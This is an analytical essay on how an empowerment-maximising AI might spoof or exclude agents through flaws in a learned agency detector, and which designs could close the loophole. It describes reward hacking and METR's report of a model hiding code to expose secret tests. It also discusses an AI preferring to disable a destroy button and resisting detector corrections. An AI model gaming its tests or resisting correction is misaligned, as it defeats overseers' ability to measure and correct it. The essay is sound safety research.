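It would support the worry about spoofing if the control assistants freed her while those with the detector filled the grid with bots, and if her own power fell further behind the score as training went on. The evidence would be stronger if this happened with several separately trained detectors, since a single detector might just be inaccurate.

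An experiment can provide evidence against the worry only if the assistant has a chance to spoof and a reason to do it. Even then, if the assistant never creates bots, the detector might have rejected them all, or the assistant might not have searched hard enough to find one that would pass. On a small grid, the researchers could check this by testing every available bot against the detector. If none passed, even as they added more kinds of bot, they could attribute the result to the detector. If some did pass, the assistant had just failed to find them, and a stronger planner might find them.

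A second version, with two people and no bots, could test exclusion. It would use Heitzig and Potham's rule instead of the sum and let the assistant freeze people, as in Yang's last gridworld. A detector that had learned to recognise agents by their movement might stop counting a frozen person. Since Heitzig and Potham's rule rewards dropping the weaker person from the count, the assistant would have a reason to freeze whichever person most needed its help. If it did so with the learned detector but not with a fixed list of both people, that would be direct evidence of exclusion.

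## Can a learned agency detector withstand a planner that profits from its errors?

Nobody has yet run the experiment with bots and a learned detector. For now, the reason to expect spoofing is an argument, together with evidence about other learned scores. The argument has four premises:

1. Designers can train the detector on only a limited set of examples.
2. The planner considers futures unlike those examples.
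3. Some of those futures contain things that are cheap to make and that the detector wrongly counts as agents.
4. The planner will find such futures and choose them.

If all four premises are true, the AI will produce fake agents whenever they add more to its score than helping people does. A parallel argument applies to people the detector wrongly excludes. The argument fails if any premise is false, and there is a serious objection to each.

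### Examples and unfamiliar futures

The designers could train the detector on millions of examples of people, animals, machines and films, which may be enough if Cannell is right that agency is easy to recognise. But the examples can only include things that exist or that somebody has thought to simulate, and the AI can build things nobody has thought of. For example, a million films of people walking do little to teach a detector how to classify a program that replays one of those walks. More examples help mainly if they add new kinds, and the designers can't list every kind in advance.

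However, a planner might never consider strange futures. In the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell sketches a planner that picks each future with probability proportional to its likelihood under the world model times its score. He says this avoids plans that exploit the scoring, because prediction and scoring form a single objective. The planner would then rarely choose a future full of bots, as long as the world model assigned that future a low probability.

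This protection depends on how large the score can get. Suppose the AI helps forty residents in one future, which has a probability of 0.9 and a score of 400 bits, giving it a weight of 360. Another future contains a billion bots and has a probability of one in a million and a score of 2 billion bits, giving it a weight of 2,000. The planner would choose the bots more than five times as often as the residents. If no future could score more than 1,000 bits, the b

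 future would have a weight of at most 0.001, and the planner would almost never choose it. Cannell's planner therefore answers the argument only if something else limits the score.

Unfamiliar futures can also cause errors in the world model, whose predictions are the detector's only input. Even a perfect detector would count people who will never exist if the world model wrongly predicted them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which studies this kind of error in general, calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one plan above another that is actually better. The paper proves that if the AI can choose freely among plans that mix actions in any proportion, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all plans correctly or ranks them all the same.

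The paper also calculates how far ahead an AI can plan before such reversals might become large. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting one step, measured as the greatest amount by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of outcomes. Let ε be the largest reversal the designers will tolerate, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The AI is safe in this sense if the number of steps it effectively plans ahead is less than

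√(ε / δ)

With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, this is 100 steps, or about four days if each step is an hour. An AI that plans ten years ahead in hourly steps could earn up to 87,600. Even if the designers accepted a reversal of 1% of that, its error at each step would have to stay below about one in nine million.

The guarantee ends beyond that horizon, although a large reversal need not occur. Cannell's reason for using empowerment is that power and people's real goals converge more closely as the AI looks further ahead. This result conflicts with that reason, because looking further ahead also removes the guarantee against model errors.

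### How likely is a mistake?

A very accurate detector might seem safe. Suppose it makes a mistake in only one plan out of a million, and the planner considers ten million plans. The chance that it makes no mistake at all is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005%

so the chance of at least one mistake is about 99.995%.

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors on different plans are independent, but with real plans they are not. The ten million plans might be variations on a thousand themes, with the detector either right about every variation on a theme or wrong about them all. The detector would then have only a thousand independent chances to make a mistake, and the probability of at least one would be 0.1%. But a mistake about one theme would give the planner about ten thousand plans to choose from.

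A detector's error rate on ordinary scenes is little evidence of how often it will be wrong about the plans that score highest. A planner that searches step by step can find the detector's errors much more often than random testing would, because a plan that fools the detector slightly also scores slightly higher, and the planner can keep searching in that direction.

Many of the detector's mistakes would not help the planner. Mistaking a garden statue for a person would not raise the score, because a statue has no actions and so has 0 bits of empowerment. A useful fake agent has to pass the detector, have many options, and take fewer resources per bit than helping a person. Bots easily meet the last two conditions, so the argument depends on whether the detector can reject every kind of bot that is not an agent.

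### What the theorems on reward hacking prove

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies a more general version of this question. It compares a true reward, which measures what the designers want, with a proxy, which the AI maximises. The pair is "hackable" if there are two plans that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Here the true reward would be the empowerment of the intended beneficiaries, and the proxy would be the empowerment of everything the detector identifies as an agent.

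One of their examples is a robot that has to clean three equally important rooms. The same arithmetic applies to three residents who each gain one bit if the AI helps them. Suppose the detector recognises Ann and Beth but misses Clara. If the AI either helps each resident or doesn't, the pair is unhackable, because helping Clara instead of Ann is never worth more than helping Ann. If the detector also misses Beth, the pair becomes hackable, because the AI then prefers helping only Ann, which is worth one bit, to helping Beth and Clara, which is worth two.

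If the AI can also choose plans that succeed only some of the time, even a detector that misses only Clara is hackable, because the AI prefers a 50% chance of helping Ann to certainly helping Clara. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all plans exactly as the true reward does and those that give every plan the same score. Limiting the AI to plans that score nearly the highest on the proxy doesn't help.

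If the AI has only a finite list of plans, there is always some proxy that differs from the true reward without reversing any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later added a small technical condition to this result. But the theorem doesn't include a method for finding such a proxy, and a detector trained on examples would match one only by luck.

These results are weaker evidence for spoofing than they may appear, because the definition is so strict that nearly harmless errors count. Suppose a detector recognises everyone correctly, but the system weights Ann's bits at 1.01 and Beth's at 1. Giving each of them 10 bits is worth 20 bits in truth and 20.1 on the proxy. Giving Ann 19.95 bits and Beth none is worth 19.95 in truth and about 20.15 on the proxy. The pair is hackable, but the reversal costs 0.05 bits in total, and the system contains no fake agents at all. (It is very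 unfair to Beth, but a plain sum ignores that too.)

The definition also covers both an AI that overlooks an excellent plan and one that chooses a terrible plan, although the second is far more worrying. The proofs assume a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. An other-empowering AI may not fit this, since a person's power can depend on what the AI will do later. Most importantly, the theorems show that a reversal exists somewhere, but not that it involves something easy to produce or that a planner will reach it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

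### Could the AI correct for its detector?

An AI clever enough to find the detector's mistakes might also recognise them as mistakes. It could then treat the detector's output as evidence about which agents are really there, instead of maximising that output.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study how much true reward an AI loses when it knows only the reward it observes in each state, which may be wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

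If a sensor can make any kind of error, no AI can do well in every world. Each world has a mirror world in which good and bad states are swapped, but the sensor's errors make everything look the same. An AI must act identically in both, so it does badly in at least one. Its worst result is at least half as bad as the worst result of any AI. In the mirror of the care home, the bots are people and the residents are machines, but the detector produces the same list. This sounds absurd because we know what residents are, but an AI with no other source of information wouldn't know.

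Everitt and colleagues then make the problem easier by assuming that only a few states have wrong rewards, but they still construct cases in which an AI that tries to work out the true reward does almost as badly as possible. If errors could occur in 100 states, the AI might lose 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step, even though only two states actually have wrong rewards. It ends up in whichever state looks best to it, and it cannot learn from its observations that this state is one of the two.

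They find that the AI can avoid this problem if it can learn about a state without being in it. For example, the robot could ask someone while it is in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most q viewpoints are unreliable, the AI can learn the true reward of any state it can check from more than 2q viewpoints by taking a majority vote. If two viewpoints are unreliable, five are enough, because at least three will be right. One viewpoint that is certain to be reliable would also be enough.

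This helps if a camera in one wing of the care home is broken, because an observer elsewhere could correct the error. It helps much less against a fake agent. The theorem assumes that an error depends on where the observer is, not on what it observes, but a bot built to look like a person can fool the same detector from any angle. Five copies of that detector would all classify the bot as a person. Five detectors with different training would be better, but only if most of them didn't make the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues note that errors of judgement probably need different assumptions from sensor faults.

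### What happens when systems optimise a learned score

The theory leaves open whether a planner would find the detector's mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that this depends partly on the AI's incentives and on how much computing power it has to search for an exploit. An AI is more likely to exploit a helper model if its training rewards it for the helper's output, and less likely if its goal has little to do with that output. The incentive is strongest with an agency detector, because the detector's list of agents directly determines the planner's score.

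The best measurements come from reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a language model optimises such a score too hard. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised the language model against the smaller ones and tracked the gold score.

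At first, both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. They fitted two formulas to the gold score, one for each method of optimisation:

- **Best-of-n**, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one: R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning**, where training makes highly rated answers more likely: R = d(α − β log d)

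Here R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the answers have moved from the language model's original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the smaller model's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

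If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks when the reward model picks the best of about 150 answers and falls back to its starting value at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The fall is important because simple random errors wouldn't cause it. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, picking higher scores still raises the true value by half as much as the score, on average. More optimisation would help less than it seemed to, but it would never do harm. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models must have had errors of some other kind. An agency detector would be relatively safe if its mistakes were scattered like random noise, but not if it accepted whole categories of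 easily made fakes.

Several of their findings are encouraging. Larger reward models held up better, as did those trained on more data, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. But α and β changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each equal improvement required multiplying the size by the same factor.

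Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found the same rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the shape is better established than the exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no explicit law for it. This means nobody can use their formulas to calculate how many examples a detector would need.

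The experiments had no agents to detect, and the language model could only write answers, not build things. They support the claim that optimising a learned score eventually exploits its errors, but we can't infer from them whether an agency detector would reach its peak after a thousand plans or a trillion.

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice. More recent systems exploit faults in their tests often enough to make the results hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model raised its score by exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions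 to expose information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

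METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. The last row is the relevant one for an other-empowering AI, because the AI gets credit for everything its detector accepts. METR could produce the first row only because it had a way of finding the cheating that did not depend on the model's score.

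This is good evidence that a capable system will often find errors that raise its score, but it doesn't show how many errors a good detector would have, because the faults were in test software rather than a trained classifier. METR also believes that the prompt and the wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions might reduce the cheating. But a planner that only ranks plans by score has no other instructions to follow.

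### Training the detector against fakes

Designers could try to strengthen the detector with adversarial training, in which a system learns from examples made to fool it. They would let a planner search for fake agents in a simulation, label the ones it finds as non-agents and retrain the detector. If each round removed a whole category of fakes, a few rounds might be enough.

The board game Go is a good test of how well such defences can work. Go programs play far better than any human on average, but Wang and colleagues had already found strategies that reliably beat them. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defences on KataGo, the best freely available program. One defence added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. The retrained program resisted that attack, which shows that a defence against a fixed opponent is possible, but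 they judged the defence ultimately unsuccessful.

A Go program should be easier to defend against tricks than an agency detector. The rules of Go define exactly who has won, and learning to handle tricks need not make the program worse at ordinary games. A detector has no such rules to check its answers against, and making it stricter about bots may make it miss unusual people. For example, the resident who communicates by blinking looks less like a typical person than a well-made screen character does.

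Brood parasites put similar pressure on recognition in animals. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the host raises the chick as its own. Many hosts have evolved to throw out eggs that look unfamiliar, and many cuckoos have evolved eggs that resemble the host's. A host that is too suspicious destroys its own eggs, which limits how strict it can be. Reed warblers reject some foreign eggs but will usually feed a cuckoo chick until it is much larger than they are. Feeding any chick that begs in the nest works very well until a parasite exploits it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* similarly mentions mimicry as a case where an approximation can become dangerous.

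Hosts do sometimes become able to recognize cuckoo chicks. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia, for example, often abandon nests that contain only a cuckoo chick. But hosts and cuckoos both change over many generations, whereas a planner could try millions of fakes between two updates of the detector. The comparison supports retraining the detector repeatedly rather than leaving it fixed, and it gives little reason to expect either side to gain a permanent advantage.

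Designers might also accept a weaker goal than perfect robustness. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, say that reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than an ordinary "base" policy would. In their traffic example, a policy for a few self-driving cars meant to keep traffic flowing counts as hacking because the result is worse than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a method of correcting the reward function with feedback rules out hacking in this sense.

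If the same could be proved for a care home, the residents would be no worse off than with its usual staff. This guarantee would be useful because it would rule out the AI neglecting them entirely. But the AI could still spend most of its budget on bots, as long as the residents did as well as before.

### A detector that can say "unsure"

A detector could abstain when something is very different from its training examples, which is where the argument implies it will make mistakes. Suppose it abstains in 99% of the cases it would have got wrong. Its error rate then falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million, and the chance of at least one mistake in ten million independent plans falls from 99.995% to about 10%. But if the planner considers a billion plans, the chance is 99.995% again. Abstaining makes the search harder by a constant factor, which the planner can offset with more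 computing power. A planner could offset it faster by searching for things the detector classifies with high confidence.

The result also depends on how the score treats unsure cases. If the AI leaves them out, the blinking resident gets no help, and under Heitzig and Potham's rule the AI could raise its score by making other residents hard to recognise. If the AI counts them as agents, strange bots count fully. The AI could instead ask a person, which is safer but slow, because a planner that considers millions of strange futures would have to ask about millions of cases. Abstaining would work best if unsure cases were rare and the AI couldn't create more.

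### Is finding oneself as hard as finding others?

Cannell argues that a selfish AI faces the same technical obstacles as an altruistic one, and this applies to detecting agents. If detection were too unreliable to use, a selfish AI couldn't find itself in the futures it predicts.

Cannell also thinks that recognising oneself and recognising others are closely related skills. Humans learn to recognise themselves in a mirror by about the age of two, which requires them to understand that their actions control a body in the world. An AI that can predict its own behaviour can use much of the same processing to predict others. In chess and Go, for instance, both people and programs predict an opponent's moves with the model they use for their own. Cannell suggests that an agent starts by using its model of itself to model anyone else, and builds a separate model of that individual once it has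 enough evidence.

But an AI can find itself in a way that doesn't work for anyone else, because it has a record of the commands it has sent. It can send twenty random commands to move left or right and check which object moves accordingly. An unrelated object would match all twenty only about once in a million times. The AI can't run this test on a resident, because it doesn't issue the commands that move her and has no record of what she was trying to do. It has to infer both from her behaviour, and a fake agent exploits that inference. It must also do this for many people at once without knowing how many there are, while a selfish AI usually needs to find only one agent.

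Using the AI's model of itself as a template could even bias the detector. A bot made from the AI's own code would match the template very well, but a person with dementia might match it poorly.

An AI would find it harder to identify its own future self in the distant future. It can't send a test command to a machine that won't exist for thirty years, and by then the AI may have rewritten its code or made a thousand copies of itself. It would need some standard for which future system counts as itself. A selfish planner could then build a small program that met the standard and give it an enormous range of choices. Here, Cannell is right that both kinds of AI face much the same problem.

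This similarity doesn't make the altruistic AI safer. If both fail, a selfish AI serves a fake version of itself and an altruistic AI serves fake people, so real people get nothing from either. A selfish AI can also do a lot of damage before its mistake matters, because it only needs to know which computers and bank accounts it controls now, whereas an altruistic AI has to keep identifying the right people for as long as it acts for them.

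### Correct detections

Even if adversarial training eliminated the detector's errors, it would still count trivial agents that meet its definition, as the lamp program meets Kenton and colleagues' definition. The planner could exploit these agents without seeking out strange futures or gaps in the training examples, and tests for errors wouldn't detect the problem because the detector would be classifying them correctly. Robustness can only ensure that a detector applies its definition correctly, so the designers would have to exclude trivial agents some other way.

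## Which designs would close the loophole, and at what cost?

### A fixed list of people

The simplest way to exclude the lamp program is to give the AI a list of names instead of a definition of an agent. Heitzig and Potham's model works like this, taking the set of humans as an input. In the care home, the list would contain the forty residents. The AI would gain nothing by building bots, because its score would still have forty entries. It would also have no reason to favour the ordering program or the company that owns the building, because neither is on the list.

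A list can also prevent exclusion if the designers never remove anyone. A resident who dies or falls into a coma then stays on the list with 0 bits of power, and the AI can't gain by losing track of her. The dead don't dominate a rule that protects the weakest, because under Heitzig and Potham's conditions, someone whose power is the same whatever the AI does doesn't affect how it ranks the situations it could bring about at a given moment.

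The AI still has to find each person in the futures it predicts, so its detector must now recognize Ann instead of agents in general. A robot that passes for Ann could take her place, and so could an altered Ann who cares only about influence, as Charlie Steiner feared. This is still an improvement, because the AI would serve at most forty impostors instead of a million bots, and Ann's friends can check whether someone is Ann far more easily than anyone can check whether a program is an agent.

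The main drawback of using a list of everyone alive today is that it leaves out people born later, and roughly 130 million babies are born each year. Designers could add each child at birth, but an AI that foresaw the additions would encourage births if it added up people's scores and discourage them if it used Heitzig and Potham's rule. Designers could avoid this by having the AI score each plan only for the people on today's list, but a plan that polluted a river for a century would then lose points only for the harm to people already alive.

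Heitzig and Potham noted in 2025 that problems with population ethics and with who counts as human might arise in very large settings under any approach to alignment. Their claim is mostly fair. An AI that satisfies people's preferences also needs to know whose preferences count, and it could score well by creating beings that are easy to satisfy. An assistant that just follows its owner's instructions is an exception, because it doesn't have to count anyone.

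### Counting only agents the AI did not create

Designers could count only agents that the AI did not bring about, which could let the list grow without letting the AI add to it. This would be a stricter reading of "all exogenous agents", a phrase that *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses for everyone except the assistant. Under this rule, the bots on the server would add nothing to the score.

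Suppose the AI finds a treatment that cures a couple's infertility, and they have a daughter. She exists because of something the AI did, just as a bot would, so the rule doesn't count her. The AI would have no reason to help her, but it would still count the choices her parents lose by having her. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a similar example, in which a family that has a child has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, and adds that nobody wants an assistant to stop families from having children for that reason.

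If each parent has 2 bits before the birth and 1.8 after it, and the daughter will have 2, the sum rises from 4 to 5.6 when it includes her and falls to 3.6 when it doesn't. An AI that leaves her out might still offer the treatment, because being able to have a child gives the parents another option, but it would prefer that they never have one.

The rule would exclude many other children. Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that if a child's parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child, from different cells. An AI that affects when people get home from work, or whom they meet, therefore affects which children exist. If "brought about" means "would not have existed without the AI", nearly every child born after a few decades of widespread use would fail the test. If the rule instead counted only people who would be alive today without the AI, it would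 also exclude adults whose lives the AI had saved.

Designers could instead exclude only agents that the AI designed. The daughter would count, since her genes come from her parents, and the bots would not. But the AI could pay a software company to write the bots, or publish a free tool with which other people make them. The designers would have to decide how much help amounts to designing. A low limit might exclude the daughter because the AI helped to choose the embryo, while a high one would let the company's bots pass. Wherever they set the limit, the rule would not exclude programs that were running before the AI arrived, so the AI could still favour the ordering program over the residents.

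### Verified identity

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in networks, where one participant can pose as many. John Douceur named this a Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He considered computers that know each other only through messages, with no trusted authority to verify their identities. In such a network, one computer can test an unfamiliar one only by demanding something that uses up resources, such as the answer to a hard puzzle.

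Douceur showed that an attacker with the resources of 1,000 minimal computers can pass such a test as 1,000 separate participants. If the tests don't all take place at the same time, the attacker can reuse its resources for one identity after another and present an unlimited number. Letting participants vouch for each other doesn't solve this, because if any three accepted identities can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker that gets three fakes accepted can add as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests to an unrealistic degree. This result holds even for an attacker that cannot break encryption.

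Douceur's result applies to any detector that counts online accounts, because an AI that runs a data centre has far more resources than a minimal computer. It also weakens the majority vote in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, because an AI that can create extra viewpoints can outvote the reliable ones. It doesn't apply if someone can meet each resident in person, since Douceur's computers communicate only through the network.

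*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government office, supply the missing authority. The issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and then gives her one. She can use it to prove to a website that she is a person without revealing who she is. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a human in person or break good cryptography.

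In 2026, such credentials exist only in partial forms. European Union law gives member states until the end of the year to offer a digital identity wallet, but the wallet is mainly meant to prove who someone is, or facts such as their age. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that each user is new. Regulators in several countries have ordered it to stop or to delete data. Neither system covers everyone, and nobody seems to have tied an AI's objective to such a credential.

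In the care home, credentials would stop the AI from adding bots to its list. The designers would also have to decide in advance whether a copied upload gets its own credential. But a credential doesn't show who is in control, so if a resident lets the robot porter act in her name, the AI gets credit for the porter's choices as if they were hers. The AI could also gain credit by deceiving the issuer, for example with forged birth certificates.

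People who can't enrol would lose the AI's help. They include refugees without documents, people with dementia who can't complete the process, and anyone whose eyes the scanner can't read. Expired credentials could also exclude people, so the designers would have to keep them on the list after their credentials lapsed.

### Giving some agents more weight

Designers could instead put everything on the list and multiply each entry's bits by a weight. A resident might have a weight of 1 and a bot 0.001. If each bot had as many bits as a resident, the AI would need a thousand bots to match one resident.

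With a weighted sum, the AI spends money where it buys the most weighted bits. If a bit costs 1 unit of money for a resident and 0.1 units for a bot, as in the earlier example, a bot's weight must be below 0.1 for the AI to prefer the resident. A weight of 0.001 protects the resident at those prices, but if cheaper hardware lowers the cost of a bot's bit to 0.0005 units, the AI will spend everything on bots. Any weight above zero fails once bots become cheap enough, and a weight of zero requires deciding that bots don't count, which the designers were trying to avoid.

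Designers would also have to choose what the weight depends on. A computer can estimate complexity, but the AI could raise a bot's score by adding a large neural network that the bot never uses. By some standard measures of complexity, a file of random numbers scores close to the maximum for its length. Weighting by complexity might also give a newborn baby less weight than a web browser.

Weights based on moral status would more closely match what people care about. Designers would have to say how much each kind of being matters and why, perhaps because it can suffer or make plans for its life. None of the tests for agency can check whether something suffers, so the AI would have to work with probabilities. Even if each bot had only a one-in-a-million chance of mattering as much as a person, a billion of them would together count as a thousand people.

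Empowerment was supposed to work without anyone writing down human values, but a table of moral weights is a list of human values. Choosing the weights is also a political decision. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that power has historically been unequally distributed, so practitioners must take care over whose empowerment they maximise. The paper adds that anyone could use the same method to handicap political opponents by reversing the sign in the objective, and giving those opponents a negative weight would have the same effect.

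### Limiting the search

All the designs so far change who counts. A different approach leaves the detector alone and makes the planner less likely to find and choose plans that exploit it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a planner, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work, explains the motive with an AI that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Her method works in three steps:

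1. Choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under some ordinary way of acting, such as that of a human manager.
2. Rank the plans by score and keep the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q.
3. Pick one of these plans at random, in proportion to its base probability.

Step 3 makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose a human manager would fill a server with bots to raise the score once in a million times, and the AI picks from the top 1%. Then

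chance of spoofing ≤ base probability / q = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand, however high the plan scores. A maximiser would choose the same plan every time if it scored highest.

This is the only design here with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the detector being right. But the guarantee bounds the combined probability of all spoofing plans, so if there were a thousand different plans, each with a base probability of one in a million, the bound would be 10%. It also applies to only one choice at a time. An AI that made an independent choice every hour could have up to a 63% chance of spoofing at least once within 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

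The quantilizer offers no protection against a route that people already take often. If one manager in twenty would put the company's interests before the residents', the bound on the probability that the AI does the same is 0.05/0.01, or 5, which limits nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The base distribution also has to remain based on human choices. If the designers retrained it on the AI's own choices, the probability of a spoofing plan could rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, then to one in a hundred, and in the next round the bound would reach 1.

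A safer quantilizer is also less useful. Choosing from the top 1% gives the AI the sort of plan that a manager would think of once in a hundred attempts. This might produce an excellent staff rota, but almost never a cure for infertility. A smaller q allows better plans but weakens the bound, which disappears by q = 0.000001. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply in the comments on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organisation.

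Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation is similar to quantilization but gives much weaker protection. Their 2026 rule makes an action's probability proportional to 2^(β_r × score), with the score measured in bits. A higher β_r makes the AI favour high-scoring actions more strongly. With β_r = 5, the value they used in their 2025 experiment, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely. If a million honest actions have the same score and one spoofing action scores 4 bits higher, the spoofing action is 2²⁰ (about 1,050,000) times as likely as any one honest action, so the AI chooses it slightly more than half the time. A quantilizer that started from equal probabilities and kept the top 1% would choose it about once in 10,000 times.

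A gain of 4 bits is quite possible under their rule. If one resident has 0 bits and another has 4, excluding the weaker one raises the score by about that much. A lower β_r would help, but Heitzig and Potham point out that it would also make the AI take more actions that disempower people by its own measure. Even with β_r = 5 and only two actions to choose from, the AI would take the one it rated one bit worse about 3% of the time.

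Cannell's idea of sampling futures in proportion to their probability times their value protects people only if the score has a ceiling, as the example with a billion bots showed. With a ceiling of 100 times the average score, a one-in-a-million future would be chosen at most once in ten thousand draws, just as with the quantilizer. The drawback is that the AI would score two very good futures the same if both exceeded the ceiling.

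### Judging plans by the present detector

None of these limits deals directly with an AI that alters its own detector. The designers can remove the incentive to do this by having the AI judge predicted futures with its present detector and by not training it on a later detector's totals. Under this design, if forty residents have 10 bits each, a plan to make the detector also count 1,000 thermostats with 1 bit each would still score 400 bits, not 1,400.

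The AI can still raise its score by creating agents. If it builds 1,000 bots with 1 bit each that the present detector already accepts, its score rises to 1,400. Favouring also raises the score, for the same reason. Under a rule that rewards exclusion, so does changing a resident until she no longer meets the definition, because the present detector would correctly report the change.

This design also preserves the detector's mistakes. Suppose the designers discover that the AI ignores the resident who communicates by blinking, and they want to install a better detector. The current detector doesn't classify that resident as an agent, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change, which would divert effort from those it does classify as agents.

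Cannell thinks corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, is useful only if the AI doesn't start with the right objective. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that corrigibility isn't needed if empowering humans is enough. But a detector will almost certainly have mistakes when people first use it, so by his own test corrigibility is needed here.

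Heitzig and Potham's analysis suggests that an empowerment objective provides some corrigibility, but not enough. They studied a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help, and leaves the pause button working. But if a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot allows pausing only if it expects her to use the button less than about one time in eleven. An AI that counted bots could object to a new detector in the same way, because the bots would permanently lose its help.

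The designers could give only people the right to update the detector and have the AI treat each update as an outside event it can't influence. In practice, the AI could influence those people, since it talks to them every day.

### What each design leaves open

| Design | What it closes | What it leaves open | Whom it wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Creating bots, favouring anything off the list | Impostors, changes to the people listed | Everyone born later, animals, any digital minds that matter |
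| Origin rule | Creating bots directly | Favouring existing programs, bots that others make with the AI's help | The daughter, and most later children if the rule is strict |
| Verified identity | Adding bots or unverified copies | People who act as puppets, a deceived issuer | People who can't enrol, animals |
| Weights | Favouring bots, while they cost enough | Bots in bulk, bots padded to raise their weight | Anyone whose weight is too low |
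| Quantilizer | Most use of rare plans, whatever the route | Common kinds of favouring, many repeated choices | Nobody by rule, but everyone loses the best plans |
| Present detector | Gains from altering the detector | Creating, favouring, changes to people | Anyone the detector misses now, perhaps for good |

Several of these designs work better together. A fixed list prevents the AI from creating beneficiaries, the present-detector rule stops it from gaining by editing the list, and a quantilizer makes the AI unlikely to choose an unusual way of replacing Ann. All three leave out the next generation, unless people keep adding to the list.

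### Narrow and broad recognition

A narrow rule, such as a list of living people, keeps bots out but also excludes future people, animals and any digital minds that may matter. A broad rule, such as Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, might include all of these, but also the lamp program. Cannell prefers broad conceptions because he thinks they last better as circumstances change. This is a good argument when nobody is trying to exploit the detector, but it is weaker when a planner can create whatever the conception includes.

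If a narrow rule omits ten people, those ten lose the AI's help. A broad rule can do more damage by admitting a kind of bot that takes little computing power. The AI can then make as many of these bots as its computers can run, and everyone else may lose its help if its objective adds up scores across agents. This favours starting with a narrow rule and widening it. But the people left out may be harmed as well as neglected, as the bystander was in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

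Designers could use a narrow list for the people the AI empowers and a broad one for those it must not harm. Heitzig and Potham's proposal to use long-term human power as a constraint suggests a way to protect those on the broad list. Under it, an AI could help its owner only in ways that didn't reduce everyone's total power. If the constraint protected each agent separately, a new bot could not make up for harm to a cat or a newborn, and the AI would gain nothing by creating one.

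The designers would still have to decide how broad the second list should be. If it included every program, the AI might not be allowed to switch off a computer, and anyone could block the AI's actions by putting bots in its way. Heitzig and Potham warn that some versions of their constraint may be impossible to satisfy, and a longer list of protected agents makes this more likely.

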